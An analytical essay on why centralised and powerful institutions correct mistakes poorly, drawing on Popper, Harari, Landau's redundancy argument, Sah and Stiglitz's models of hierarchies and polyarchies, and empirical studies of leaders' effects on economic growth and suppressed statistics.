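# Error correction in centralised institutions: the WHO's response to COVID-19 and the concentration of power over AI

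## The argument, and what correcting a mistake requires

An institution corrects an error when its people notice a mistake, report it, change the decision and tell everyone who relied on it. Philosophers, historians and students of public administration have long argued that centralised and powerful institutions do this badly, because concentrating authority leaves fewer people able to find and undo a mistake. The argument is common in debates about dictatorship, state planning and monopoly. Critics have also applied it to the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, whose guidance governments around the world consulted during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make a similar case against letting a few people or organisations control the most advanced systems.

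In steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. Every institution makes mistakes, however able and honest its staff.
2. An institution corrects a mistake only when someone can notice it, speak about it and force a change.
3. Centralisation and concentrated power remove such people, or take away their means of acting.
4. Mistakes in centralised and powerful institutions therefore last longer and reach more people.

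The WHO is a hard test of this argument because it strongly influences what counts as sound advice but has almost no power to make anyone follow it. The question is most serious for advanced AI, because the few people, companies or states that control it might gain enough power to silence, or no longer need, everyone who could correct them.

The disputed part of the argument is its claim that centralisation and power remove the people who could correct an institution's mistakes. The short version, "centralised power cannot correct itself", oversimplifies that claim.

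### Fewer checks, wider reach, less reason to listen

People who use the short version usually have three separate claims in mind. One is that fewer people can contest a decision. If forty national regulators each examine a new drug, forty groups of staff have a chance to find that it damages the liver, but only one group does if a single regulator decides for all forty countries.

A different claim is that each mistake by a centralised institution reaches more people. This would hold even if the institution corrected itself very quickly, but it need not mean that more people are affected on average. Suppose ten regulators each cover a tenth of a population, and each independently has a one-in-ten chance of wrongly approving a dangerous drug. On average, a tenth of the population gets the drug. The average is the same if a single regulator with the same one-in-ten chance decides for everybody,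 but then either everybody gets the drug or nobody does. If everybody does, there is no neighbouring country without the drug to compare against. However, a single regulator can withdraw the drug everywhere with one order, whereas separate regulators would each have to discover the problem and act.

The remaining claim is that leaders whom nobody can remove have less reason to listen. Karl Popper, the Austrian-born philosopher of science and politics, argued in his essay *On the Theory of Democracy* (1987) that a government has a strong incentive to keep people content with it if voters can throw it out, and loses that incentive once it knows they cannot easily do so. A government that is hard to remove may have many well-informed critics and ignore them.

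Centralisation alone does not cause a shortage of checks. France sets one national school curriculum, but French judges can annul a minister's decision, state auditors can examine the ministry's spending, and voters can dismiss the government. A country that centralises a decision loses one particular check, the chance to compare the results of neighbouring bodies that decided differently. Whether it ends up with fewer checks overall depends on which others its people build.

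### Centralisation, concentrated power and advisory authority

Centralisation means that one or a few bodies take decisions that many bodies could take separately. Concentrated power means that a few people or bodies can make others comply, or deny them alternatives, with little risk that anyone will overrule or remove them. An organisation has advisory authority when it cannot compel people but influences them because they recognise it as the source of guidance.

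Each can exist without the other two. An office that buys road salt for twelve towns centralises their purchasing, but any town can leave at the end of the year and nobody asks the office for advice. A nineteenth-century mine owner who owned the only houses and the only shop in a remote settlement had concentrated power over the people there, but hundreds of owners across the industry made the same decisions separately, and nobody looked to any one of them for guidance. Cochrane, an international network that reviews medical evidence, has only advisory authority, since doctors and ministries consult its reviews and then decide for themselves.

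The WHO of the pandemic years was closest to Cochrane, and even a severe critic accepted in 2023 that it could only make recommendations. In *Can We Trust the World Health Organization with So Much Power?* (2023), the sociologist Robert Dingwall argued that the organisation wanted far too much authority. He was writing about draft amendments to the International Health Regulations (IHR), the binding treaty rules under which states report outbreaks and the WHO issues alerts and advice. On his reading, the drafts would have turned recommendations into commands and made the Director-General, the head of the WHO, answerable to no representative body or tribunal.

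An adviser can reduce the independent checks on its advice without compelling anyone. Dingwall counts it in the WHO's favour that many African countries looked to it first for their pandemic influenza planning instead of writing their own documents. For a ministry with a handful of epidemiologists, this saves money and probably produces a better plan, but it may also leave the ministry with nobody who could tell where the plan is wrong. An independent check is a person or body that can find and contest a mistake without the permission of those who made it, and that is not prone to the same mistake for the same reason. A ministry that copies the WHO's plan needs no permission to object, but it is not an independent check because it also copies any errors in the plan.

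### The four stages of a correction

Suppose a hospital committee issues a dosing chart with a misplaced decimal point. To correct the mistake, someone first has to notice it. A pharmacist might see that patients on one drug keep collapsing and connect the collapses with the chart. The pharmacist then has to report it, perhaps to the people who drew up the chart and have a say in promotions. At this step it matters most whether people complain from within or leave, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called voice and exit. Next, someone with authority over the chart has to decide to change it. Finally, the committee has to publish the change, because wards will go on using the old chart until somebody tells them about the new one.

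If any of the four stages (notice, report, decide and publish) fails, the mistake goes uncorrected. Suppose each stage works 80% of the time, independently of the others. All four then work 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or about 41%. If the hospital's staff noticed every mistake, the figure would rise only to 51%, because the other three stages could still fail.

The last stage, public reversal, is the easiest to forget. Time to correction here means the interval between an institution's mistaken statement or decision and its *public* reversal. When officials quietly stop acting on a bad rule, they avoid some embarrassment, but everyone who relied on the rule is no better off.

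Concentrated power can make a mistaken policy easier to reverse, but it can also make the mistake harder to discover. An unchallenged ruler who becomes convinced that a policy is wrong can reverse it in a morning, while a coalition government or a treaty body may need years. But the ruler first has to find out that the policy is wrong. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, Popper thought that large-scale social planning tends to gather power in a few hands, and that because rulers in authoritarian societies are hostile to public criticism, the planners lose the feedback they would need to learn what their policies are doing. He also thought that sweeping plans produce more unforeseen effects than modest ones, which makes that feedback even more necessary.

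### Wrong, too sure, or too slow to change

A false statement is not always a failure. A forecaster whose probabilities are accurate will see rain on one in ten of the days given a 90% chance of staying dry. A list of an organisation's false statements is easy to compile in hindsight, and its length depends partly on how many hard questions the organisation had to answer. It therefore helps to separate false statements from unjustified confidence, which is more certainty than the evidence supported at the time, and from unjustified persistence, which is keeping to a position after the available evidence should have changed it.

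Suppose a food safety agency is investigating an outbreak of food poisoning, and on Monday its inspectors test ten bags of a suspect salad and find them all clean. The agency could reasonably announce that the salad is probably not the source, even if the salad later proves to be the source. Announcing that the salad is safe would overstate the evidence, because if one bag in twenty were contaminated, all ten would still test clean about 60% of the time (0.95^10 = 0.599). By Friday, 200 of the 220 patients report having eaten the salad, a far higher share than among healthy people in the same town. If the agency repeats Monday's announcement on Friday, its mistake has become entrenched, meaning that it has persisted after the evidence available to the institution should have changed its position.

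Entrenched mistakes bear most directly on the argument, which is about how long errors last. Overconfidence also matters, but less directly, because a firm statement from a recognised authority gives other people a reason to stop looking and so removes checks that a hedged statement would have left in place. Judging fairly how long an error persisted requires knowing when the evidence reached the institution and how strong it was at the time, which takes much more work than comparing old statements with present knowledge.

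Good error correction means keeping sound decisions as well as reversing bad ones quickly. Officials who reversed themselves whenever somebody complained would soon correct their mistakes, but they would also throw out sound decisions, because critics make mistakes too. Formal models of organisations describe this trade-off.

### Popper: getting rid of bad rulers

Popper gave the argument its best-known political form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), written as his contribution to the war against Hitler. Plato had asked who should rule the state, and had answered that the wisest should. Popper objected to the question itself, because anyone who accepts it has to answer "the best" or "the wisest", and no one can count on finding such people. He proposed asking instead how to organise political institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers cannot do "too much damage".

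Popper thought Plato's question assumed that somebody must hold supreme power, so that the only thing left to settle is who. He called this assumption the theory of unchecked sovereignty. He objected that nobody has ever held unchecked power, because even the strongest tyrant depends on secret police, henchmen and hangmen and has to make concessions to them. He also argued that the theory undermines itself logically. If the wisest person rules, that person may wisely conclude that the best person should rule instead. The best person may then hand power to the majority, and the majority may vote for a tyrant.

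Popper replaced it with a distinction between two types of government. The ruled can remove the first type without bloodshed, for instance through a general election. They can remove the second only through a successful revolution, which Popper thought meant, in most cases, that they could not remove it at all. He called the first type democracy and the second tyranny, and said that he would not quarrel over the labels. Samuel Kuypers, in a newsletter essay on what Kuypers calls "Popper's criterion", describes the peaceful replacement of rulers as a form of error correction.

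People often claim more than this for democracy. Popper expressly denied that democratic policies must be better or wiser than those of a benevolent tyrant. He held that a bad policy people can still work peacefully to change is preferable to submission to a tyranny, however wise. On his account, then, the case against concentrated power would still hold even if some concentrated power turned out to make fewer mistakes. That is a reason to be wary of testing the argument by counting errors on each side.

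Popper also did not think that spreading power among more people always makes correction easier. In the 1987 essay he attacked proportional representation, which gives each party seats in proportion to its votes. He argued that it multiplies parties and leads to coalitions in which no party bears full responsibility, so voters get used to holding nobody responsible. A leader whose party has just lost its majority may stay in office by making a deal with a small party. Popper preferred two large parties, because a crushing defeat forces the loser to face its mistakes. Political scientists can dispute his view of coalitions, but he was right that sharing a decision among a dozen bodies does not make it easier to correct if each can blame the others.

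In *Plato contra Popper on 'Who should rule?'*, Belangia questions whether Popper escaped Plato's question, asking who the "we" are who will design these institutions and why they would be any less incompetent or dishonest than the rulers they mean to restrain. On this view, no group can act politically without first deciding who rules it. The objection has some force, because someone must choose the judges and write the election law. Popper partly granted it. He compared institutions to fortresses, which must be well designed and well manned, and he admitted that no foolproof method of avoiding tyranny exists. But his proposal can work without unusually wise designers, as long as later people can remove the designers' successors and amend their designs. Fallible people have managed to set up such arrangements.

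### Harari: self-correcting mechanisms

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has brought a similar idea to a far larger readership with *Nexus* (2024), which treats states, churches and empires as information networks. He rejects the old moral that people abuse power because of a flaw in individual psychology. He argues that power comes from cooperation among large numbers of people, so an explanation of its abuse has to start there. On this view, even decent people in a badly built network will keep making the same mistake.

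A well-built network has what Harari calls a self-correcting mechanism. In *Yuval Noah Harari on Donald Trump's Core Delusion* (2026), he told the journalist Ezra Klein that he considers it the most important thing in every large human system. His favourite contrast is between the United States Constitution and the Ten Commandments. The Constitution opens with "We the people", admits in effect that people invented it, and contains an amendment procedure that later Americans could use against slavery. The Ten Commandments open with God as their author. Harari points out that they take slavery for granted when they forbid people to covet a neighbour's slaves, and that they offer no way to revise the text. People who believe that a doctrine cannot contain errors see no need for a way to find them.

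In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about the themes of *Nexus*, Harari calls a dictatorship a centralised network, in which one hub receives the information and takes all the decisions, and a democracy a distributed one. He names self-correction as a further difference, so he too treats it as separate from how widely decisions are spread. Elections are only one part of self-correction, because a government that controls the courts and the press can hold a vote every four years, win 90% of it and correct nothing. In terms of the four stages, a free press mostly helps people to notice and publish mistakes, while courts and elections force decisions.

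Harari's account of the Soviet collapse combines two explanations. The people at the centre could not process all the information that reached them, so they made bad economic decisions, and nobody could replace them or reverse those decisions. Better information processing would address only the first problem. Harari makes the same point about AI, which might be able to process a whole country's information but would still make mistakes.

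Harari also acknowledges that self-correction has a drawback. He thinks large groups need order as much as truth, and that simple, flattering stories often hold people together better than accurate ones. When Klein suggested that constant self-criticism weakens the stories that hold a nation together, Harari agreed that this is a central problem for liberal societies. Officials at an institution that depends on its reputation face a smaller version of this trade-off whenever they consider publicly admitting a mistake.

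### Landau: what a second check is worth

Neither Popper nor Harari says how many checks an institution needs. The political scientist Martin Landau came closer in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). The article begins with an emergency landing, after which Landau asked the pilot how he had brought the aircraft down with a faulty rudder. The pilot had compensated with other features of the plane. Landau concluded that an airliner is "a very redundant system", and that this redundancy makes it both reliable and adaptable.

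Administrators tended to want government with no duplication or overlap between agencies, and Eric Lofgren (2022), in *Can Defense Acquisition Become Highly Reliable?*, explains that Landau was writing against this ideal. Lofgren's example is the budgeting system that Robert McNamara introduced as US defence secretary, which was meant to expose every weapons project, find duplicates such as separate Navy and Air Force fighters, and replace them with a single best solution. Landau's alternative drew on the mathematician John von Neumann, who had studied how to build reliable systems out of unreliable parts. Designers can spend heavily trying to make each part perfect, or they can add spare parts, which Lofgren notes is usually far cheaper.

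In a passage from his book *Parallel Systems* quoted by Farnam Street, Jonathan Bendor illustrates the principle with a hypothetical car whose brake circuits each fail one time in ten. With two independent circuits, both fail one time in a hundred. With three, the driver loses all braking one time in a thousand. The engineer Eberhardt Rechtin, quoted in McCormack's *Rechtin on Ultraquality*, called this algebra "deceptively simple", because it works only if the failures are independent.

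The same arithmetic applies to how long a mistake lasts. Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that one check, such as an audit office, has a 5% chance each month of getting a certain mistake corrected, including every step from notice to publication. The average wait for an event with monthly chance *p* is 1/*p* months, so the mistake lasts 20 months on average. If four more independent checks of the same quality are added, the chance that all five fail in a given month is 0.95^5 = 0.774, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.774 = 0.226. The mistake's average duration falls to 1/0.226, or about 4.4 months.

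If the five always succeed or fail together because they read the same reports and trust the same experts, they amount to one check, and the average goes back to 20 months. As an intermediate case, suppose they act as one body in half of all months and independently in the other half.

| Checks | Chance of correction each month | Average time to correction | Chance that the mistake outlasts a year |
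|---|---|---|---|
| One | 5% | 20 months | 54% |
| Five, independent | 22.6% | 4.4 months | 5% |
| Five, acting as one in half of all months | 13.8% | 7.2 months | 17% |
| Five, always acting as one | 5% | 20 months | 54% |

The returns from adding independent checks diminish quickly. Going from one to five saves more than 15 months, and going from five to ten saves about two more. A shared blind spot can also be worse than the bottom row of the table suggests, because that row still gives the five checks a fresh 5% chance of noticing the mistake every month. If all five checkers learned the same false theory from the same textbook, their chance of noticing may be close to zero, and adding a sixth who learned it too will not help.

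A later objection is that officials, unlike brake circuits, might make less effort when they have backup. Michael Ting's *A Strategic Theory of Bureaucratic Redundancy* (2003) pointed out that earlier work on duplicate agencies took each agency's behaviour as given, and so left out collective action problems and competition. In Ting's model, agencies choose how much effort to make and may want a different policy from the politician who set them up. In the illustration, if each of five auditors relies on the other four and their individual monthly chance of success falls from 5% to 1%, the combined chance is 1 − 0.99^5, or 4.9%. The mistake then lasts a little over 20 months, slightly longer than with one auditor who knew that nobody else was looking.

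## How the number of decision-makers changes the errors made

Landau argued for spare parts as a safeguard against parts that might fail to work. But brakes can also fail by coming on when nobody has touched the pedal, and a second circuit makes that more likely because either circuit can stop the car. People who add a second judge to an organisation must similarly decide whether both judges have to say yes or one is enough, and each rule protects against a different mistake.

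### One approval or two

The economists Raaj Sah and Joseph Stiglitz built a simple model of this choice in *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985). An organisation with two members receives a series of proposals, some good and some bad, and must accept or reject each one. The members are equally able and want the same thing. Each judges independently and can tell the other only "yes" or "no".

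Sah and Stiglitz called the organisation a hierarchy if both members must approve a proposal, with the senior member seeing only what the junior has passed. They called it a polyarchy if either member can accept a proposal alone, so that a proposal one rejects goes to the other. A government department resembles a hierarchy if the civil servants' recommendations need the minister's approval. Two rival publishers resemble a polyarchy, because an author whose novel is rejected by one can submit it to the other.

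Let *p* be the chance that one member approves a proposal of a given kind. In a hierarchy both members must approve, so the proposal is accepted with chance *p*². In a polyarchy the first member approves it with chance *p*. If the first rejects it, which happens with chance 1 − *p*, the second can still approve it with chance *p*. The total chance of acceptance is *p* + (1 − *p*)*p*, or *p*(2 − *p*). This is larger than the hierarchy's chance by 2*p*(1 − *p*), whatever the quality of the proposal, so a polyarchy accepts more good proposals and more bad ones.

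Suppose each member approves 80% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones.

| Who decides | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted |
|---|---|---|
| One member alone | 80% | 40% |
| Polyarchy of two | 96% | 64% |
| Hierarchy of two | 64% | 16% |

The polyarchy accepts almost every good proposal but also nearly two-thirds of the bad ones, while the hierarchy rejects most of the bad proposals but also more than a third of the good ones.

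Switching from the hierarchy to the polyarchy raises the share of good proposals accepted by 32 percentage points and the share of bad ones by 48. The polyarchy therefore does better only when the expected gains from good proposals (their share of the total multiplied by the average benefit) are more than 48/32, or 1.5, times the expected losses from bad ones. If half of 100 proposals are good, and each good one earns £1 million while each bad one loses £1 million, the polyarchy accepts 48 good and 32 bad and makes £16 million, while the hierarchy accepts 32 good and 8 bad and makes £24 million. If each good proposal earned £2 million, the polyarchy would make £64 million and the hierarchy £56 million.

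Sah and Stiglitz pointed out that a polyarchy and a hierarchy treat a proposal identically when their members agree about it, so the choice between them matters only when one member says yes and the other says no. The polyarchy accepts these disputed proposals and the hierarchy rejects them. In the example, 60% of the disputed proposals are bad, so accepting them is worthwhile only if the good ones are valuable enough to compensate. A publisher can reasonably print a novel that divides its editors, but a nuclear regulator should not license a reactor that divides its engineers, because a bad reactor could do far more harm than a bad novel.

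Most real bodies fall between the two extremes. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, analysed committees of *n* members that accept a proposal when at least *k* approve. If each member again accepts 80% of good proposals and 40% of bad ones, a committee of three that decides by majority accepts 90% of the good and 35% of the bad, which beats a lone member on both counts. Designers can also combine the two structures. Two separate two-level hierarchies, either of which can accept a proposal, together accept 87% of the good and 29% of the bad. The 1985 paper loosely compares such an arrangement to a market economy, in which many firms each have their own chain of approval. With enough layers and units, designers could get as close to perfect decisions as they liked, but every review costs money. A two-level hierarchy needs 160 reviews for the 100 proposals,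 because the senior sees only the 60 that the junior passed, whereas the committee of three needs 300.

A central body can decide well if it includes several independent reviewers. But delegated units are equivalent to separate bodies only if the centre has firmly committed itself not to interfere. Someone with the right to intervene also acquires a duty to intervene when things go wrong, and has to collect the information needed to do so. A health minister who keeps the power to overrule hospitals will have to answer for every hospital scandal, and will soon require all hospitals to submit reports and seek prior approval. Sah and Stiglitz therefore thought it misleading to argue that a central authority can never do worse than separate bodies, on the grounds that it can always choose to delegate while they cannot choose to become one.

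An organisation's structure also affects how well it corrects mistakes, because a complaint is itself a proposal that somebody has to accept. Suppose a complaint must pass three levels of management before the board will open an inquiry, and each level passes 80% of valid complaints and 40% of mistaken ones. About 51% of valid complaints and 6% of mistaken ones would reach the board. If any of three offices with the same pass rates could open an inquiry alone, 99% of valid complaints and 78% of mistaken ones would lead to inquiries. A needless inquiry usually does much less harm than a fault that nobody investigates, so an organisation with good reasons to require many signatures for its decisions may still want to require only one for an inquiry.

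Sah (1991), in *Fallibility in Human Organizations and Political Systems*, conjectured that long chains of approval do most harm to unfamiliar ideas, which reviewers find hard to assess and explain. His examples are the photocopier, whose market almost every large office-equipment company except Xerox failed to see, and Fischer Black and Myron Scholes's paper on pricing financial options, which two economics journals rejected before one of them accepted it. If there had been only one office-equipment company or one journal, both ideas might have waited much longer. These examples are hand-picked successes, and nobody keeps a comparable list of the bad ideas that got through because a second company or journal was less careful.

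### Few rulers, larger swings

In the same article, Sah imagined a society whose political leaders, senior officials and planners share authority, and called it more centralised the fewer of them there are. He assumed that they all make mistakes, that some are much abler than others, and that nobody can reliably tell who the abler ones are before they take office.

Sah compared decision-makers to investment managers who each look after an equal share of a country's wealth. Dividing the wealth among more independent managers with similar prospects leaves the average return unchanged but makes extreme results rarer. The average of *n* independent results has a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) 1/√*n* times that of a single result, so with 100 managers the country's returns vary a tenth as much as with one.

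In politics this means that a country with a single ruler may do extremely well or extremely badly. Sah cited Lee Kuan Yew's Singapore and Park Chung Hee's South Korea as good outcomes and Idi Amin's Uganda as a bad one. He wrote that most developing countries had highly centralised governments in the previous four decades, and that all but a handful performed poorly. This was his reply to people who cite Singapore when they recommend strong rulers to poor countries. Sah assumed that centralised and decentralised societies have the same average performance in order to isolate the effect of centralisation on the spread, and did not claim that this is true.

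Sah argued that the good periods in these wider swings often do not make up for the bad ones, because a country that falls below some threshold may be unable to recover. His example is a country that loses its credit rating. Its current projects stop, borrowing stays expensive for years, and its banks and industry suffer lasting damage.

Some invented figures show how strong the effect can be. Suppose a country starts with capital worth 100, and a single ruler has an even chance in each term of adding 30 or destroying 20. After two terms the average is 110, but in a quarter of cases both terms go badly and the country has only 60. If ten people share the authority instead, and each independently has an even chance in each term of adding 3 or destroying 2, the average is still 110. But the country then falls below 70 only if at least 19 of the 20 individual results are bad, which happens about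 once in 50,000 cases. If lenders abandon any country whose capital falls below 70, the single ruler's country will also fall behind on average, because in a quarter of cases it cannot recover.

The calculation assumes that the ten people don't make the same mistake for the same reason. If forty health ministries copy the same WHO recommendation, their results will vary together, almost as if one ministry had decided for all of them.

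Defenders of centralisation have long argued that a central authority can coordinate. Lenin hoped that all of society would become "a single office and a single factory", and Soviet planners expected a single authority over farming to save enough through scale and coordination to make up for weaker incentives. Sah granted that such gains exist. But coordination relies on communication, which is prone to error, and it causes delay, because some people must wait for others to decide. Delay does the most harm when conditions are changing quickly. Even where the gains from coordination are large, one very bad ruler can push the country below the threshold and cancel those gains. Sah's point about delay is a better objection to a large planning bureaucracy than to a single decisive ruler, who has fewer people to consult than a cabinet or an alliance does. Some problems also need one shared answer,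 such as a single radio frequency for distress calls, and having ten bodies solve them differently doesn't help.

The other reply is that a country with few rulers can choose them carefully. Imperial China selected its officials by examination for most of two thousand years, and emperors sometimes supervised the examinations themselves. Britain recruited the small civil services that ran its colonies with similar care. Sah agreed that examinations are better than bribery and nepotism, but pointed out that once people understand a selection system, more of those who pass do so because they paid for coaching. He also thought that selection systems change more slowly than the abilities a country needs, and that nobody can fully foresee those abilities. A large group of decision-makers is more likely to include somebody with an ability the examiners did not think to test.

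### Who chooses the successors

Rulers and managers also choose their successors. Sah and Stiglitz (1991), in *The Quality of Managers in Centralized Versus Decentralized Organizations*, asked what happens when one person makes all these choices. Suppose an organisation has two managers, each either good or bad at choosing people. A good manager picks a good successor 80% of the time and a bad manager does so 40% of the time. If *z* is the long-run chance that a manager is good, then *z* = 0.8*z* + 0.4(1 − *z*), so *z* = 2/3.

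If each manager chooses only their own successor, the two lines of succession are independent, so both managers are bad 1/3 × 1/3 of the time, or 11.1%. Suppose instead that one of them is the boss and chooses both successors. The boss is good two-thirds of the time and then has a 0.2², or 4%, chance of picking two bad people. The boss is bad the other third of the time, and that chance is then 0.6², or 36%. Weighting the two cases by how often they occur, both successors are bad 14.7% of the time.

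| | Each chooses their own successor | The boss chooses both |
|---|---|---|
| Both good | 44.4% | 48.0% |
| One good, one bad | 44.4% | 37.3% |
| Both bad | 11.1% | 14.7% |
| Average number of good managers | 1.33 | 1.33 |

The average is unchanged, but it becomes more common for both managers to be good or both to be bad, because one person's judgement now affects both posts. Whether this harms the organisation depends on how its work is done. If one good manager is enough to catch a colleague's blunders, the organisation fails only when both are bad, which the boss's control makes more likely. If the work needs two good managers, the boss's control helps, because it makes having two good managers more likely as well.

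The difference looks small with two managers, but it grows quickly as the organisation gets larger. With 100 managers and the same probabilities, about 67 are good on average under either system. If each manager chooses their own successor, the number of good managers has a standard deviation of about 5. If one boss fills every post, the standard deviation is about 19, because a good boss appoints around 80 good managers and a bad one around 40.

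Bad periods also last longer under a single boss. A bad boss has a 40% chance of choosing a good successor, so a run of bad bosses lasts 2.5 terms on average. When two managers choose separately, a period with two bad choosers ends as soon as either picks somebody good, which has a 64% chance each term, so it lasts about 1.6 terms on average. This is the closest any of these models comes to measuring time to correction, but nobody in the model notices that the boss is bad. The period ends only when a poor judge of people happens to choose well. Sah and Stiglitz also acknowledged that they had somewhat exaggerated the boss's control, since subordinates usually have some say in appointments.

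### What happens to growth when a leader dies

If concentrated power makes economic results vary more, a change of leader should affect the economy more in an autocracy than in a democracy. This is difficult to test because the state of the economy often causes the change of leader. Voters dismiss governments in recessions, and coups are rarer when growth is high.

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided the problem by studying leaders who died in office of illness or accident, since the timing of such deaths is more or less random. Among 1,108 leaders in 130 countries between 1945 and 2000, they found 57 such deaths with enough economic data to use. For each one they compared average growth in the five years before the death with average growth in the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether growth changed more than it normally does between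 five-year periods in the same country.

The variance of changes in economic growth was 31% higher around leaders' deaths than chance would produce. Jones and Olken estimated that a leader one standard deviation better than average, meaning better than about five in six others, adds 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. They estimated 2.1 points for autocrats alone and found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. The effect was strongest in autocracies without political parties or a legislature. Growth in China averaged 1.7% a year under Mao and 5.9% after his death.

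After the 57 deaths, growth was no more likely to rise than to fall, and the average change was about a tenth of a percentage point. This is close to what Sah's model predicts, since individual rulers push growth up or down and the differences roughly cancel out. The effect of the deaths on growth disappeared when Jones and Olken pretended that each death had happened five or six years earlier, which suggests that their method was not simply detecting unstable economies.

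The contrast between autocracies and democracies was less robust. *Is Newer Better?* (Johnson, Larson and colleagues, 2009) repeated the analysis with the next version of the Penn World Table, the collection of national income estimates that Jones and Olken had used. The effect of autocrats' deaths was no longer statistically significant, while the deaths of democratic leaders now had a significant effect in the year of the death and the year after. The reversal shows how much the result depended on uncertain data. It is not evidence that democratic leaders matter more, because the new version was not obviously more accurate than the old one. Equatorial Guinea, for example, was the slowest-growing of 40 African countries between 1975 and 1999 in the older version and the second-fastest in the newer one.

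Growth is more volatile in autocracies, but Easterly and Pennings (2017) did not think that the leaders themselves explained most of the difference. In *Shrinking dictators*, they found that the standard deviation of average growth during a leader's time in office was 1.5 times as large among autocrats as among democrats. They also cited the economist Dani Rodrik's finding that growth within a country varies more under autocracy.

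To separate leaders' effects on growth from luck, Easterly and Pennings adapted a method used to estimate how much teachers contribute to pupils' test scores. They allowed for commodity prices, regional booms and slumps, lasting differences between countries, and random variation. Using one version of the Penn World Table, they estimated that the quality of leaders varied equally among autocrats and democrats, with a standard deviation of about one percentage point of growth. On a later version the figures were 1.5 points for autocrats and 1 for democrats, but a different statistical method put the autocrats' figure close to zero. The published paper, *Leader value added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2025), reported that leaders of non-democratic countries were not much more likely than democratic leaders to stand out as good or bad for growth.

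Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, reached a conclusion closer to Jones and Olken's. They studied every leader instead of only those who died in office. For each country, they measured how much of the variation in growth they could attribute to who was in office, then repeated the measurement many times with the order of the leaders shuffled and the length of each one's term unchanged. The true order fit the data better than the shuffled ones, as it should if leaders matter, and the difference was larger in autocracies than in democracies. This comparison is necessary because the raw figures are misleading. When Berry and Fowler shuffled the terms of American mayors, the shuffled terms still appeared to explain 61% of the variation in city employment.

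They also criticised the method of studying leaders' deaths. If an unexpected death disrupts a country, growth will change even when the new leader is no better or worse than the old one. This might be a bigger problem in a dictatorship with no settled succession. Jones and Olken had tried to guard against it by repeating their test without the first year or two after each death.

On this evidence, growth clearly varies more under autocrats, and their own decisions probably account for some of the difference. Researchers have not settled how much, because the estimates have changed with the dataset and the method.

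In Berry and Fowler's data, about 27% of democratic leaders leave office each year, compared with 5.5% of autocrats. At those rates, a democratic leader lasts a little under four years on average and an autocrat about eighteen. High turnover removes good leaders along with bad ones, but if a bad ruler can do cumulative damage, as Sah's threshold implies, the autocrats' longer terms are more dangerous.

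### What the models leave out

In Sah and Stiglitz's model, each proposal gets one verdict and nobody reviews the results. The model therefore shows how many bad projects an organisation accepts, but not how long it keeps them. Of 100 bad projects, a polyarchy accepts 64 and a hierarchy accepts 16. If the polyarchy's members drop each one after a month, it suffers 64 project-months of harm, while a hierarchy whose officials defend each one for twenty years suffers 3,840. With the habits swapped, the hierarchy would suffer 16 project-months of harm and the polyarchy 15,360.

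Similarly, Sah's model of rulers shows that a society with few decision-makers will have larger swings, but those swings alone do not show that it fails to learn. A single ruler might make one enormous mistake, recognise it and never repeat it. If ten separate authorities each persisted for decades with a different bad policy, the country's overall results might still look steady.

The models also leave out incentives. Sah and Stiglitz did this deliberately to show that different structures produce different errors even when everybody is honest and wants the same outcome. The case for wider swings therefore does not require corrupt or vain rulers. But the models assume that people judge equally well however much power they have, whereas in practice strong rulers may receive worse information because subordinates are afraid to give them bad news.

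The models also include no way to dismiss a bad decision-maker, which Popper saw as the purpose of political institutions. Sah and Stiglitz suspected that the case for polyarchy would be stronger if the model included a way to eliminate failing organisations, such as bankruptcy in a market, but they did not analyse this in that paper.

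## How power can weaken criticism

Power can weaken criticism in at least four ways that Sah and Stiglitz's models leave out. Subordinates may hide bad news, and powerful people may ignore the advice that does reach them. People whom an institution serves badly may have nowhere else to go, and its leaders may be unwilling to admit a mistake once many people rely on it. The evidence for these mechanisms is uneven, and some powerful central bodies correct themselves well.

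### Subordinates hide bad news

Soviet statisticians counted about 162 million people in the 1937 census, several million fewer than Stalin had expected, partly because so many had died in the famine of 1932–33. Stalin's government suppressed the results and had several of the organisers shot. The people who ran the next census therefore knew they were expected to report a higher count.

Governments still distort their figures. Martinez (2022), in *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, compared the economic growth that governments reported with the growth in night-time light that satellites recorded. The same increase in light came with more reported growth in autocracies than in democracies, even after allowing for many other differences between the countries. Martinez estimated that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%. At that rate, a government whose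 economy grew by 4% a year would report 5.4%, and after twenty years the economy would officially be 2.9 times its original size, when it was really 2.2 times.

Governments exaggerated more when they had more reason to. An early draft, *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Estimates?* (2018), gave years of low growth and the run-up to elections as examples. In the Harris School of Public Policy's *Q&A* about the research, Martinez said that autocracies avoid inflating figures that outsiders can verify, such as trade, and mostly inflate public investment and government consumption. This is good evidence that independent checks restrain people who would otherwise mislead.

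Inflated growth figures do not necessarily show that rulers lack information. A dictator who orders statisticians to add a percentage point to growth knows the true figure and misleads only lenders and the public. Rulers can also look for sources that their subordinates do not control. According to a leaked American diplomatic cable from 2007, Li Keqiang, then a provincial party chief and later China's premier, called local GDP figures "man-made" and preferred to watch electricity use, rail freight and bank lending.

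China's Great Famine of 1959–61 is a clearer case of a central government failing to respond to what was happening in its own country. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts rural deaths at between 16.5 and 45 million. Yet rural areas on average kept enough food to avoid a severe famine if people had shared it evenly. An earlier version of the paper estimated that food production in 1959 was almost three times what the population needed to survive. In normal years, regions that grew more food per person had lower death rates, but during the famine they had higher ones.

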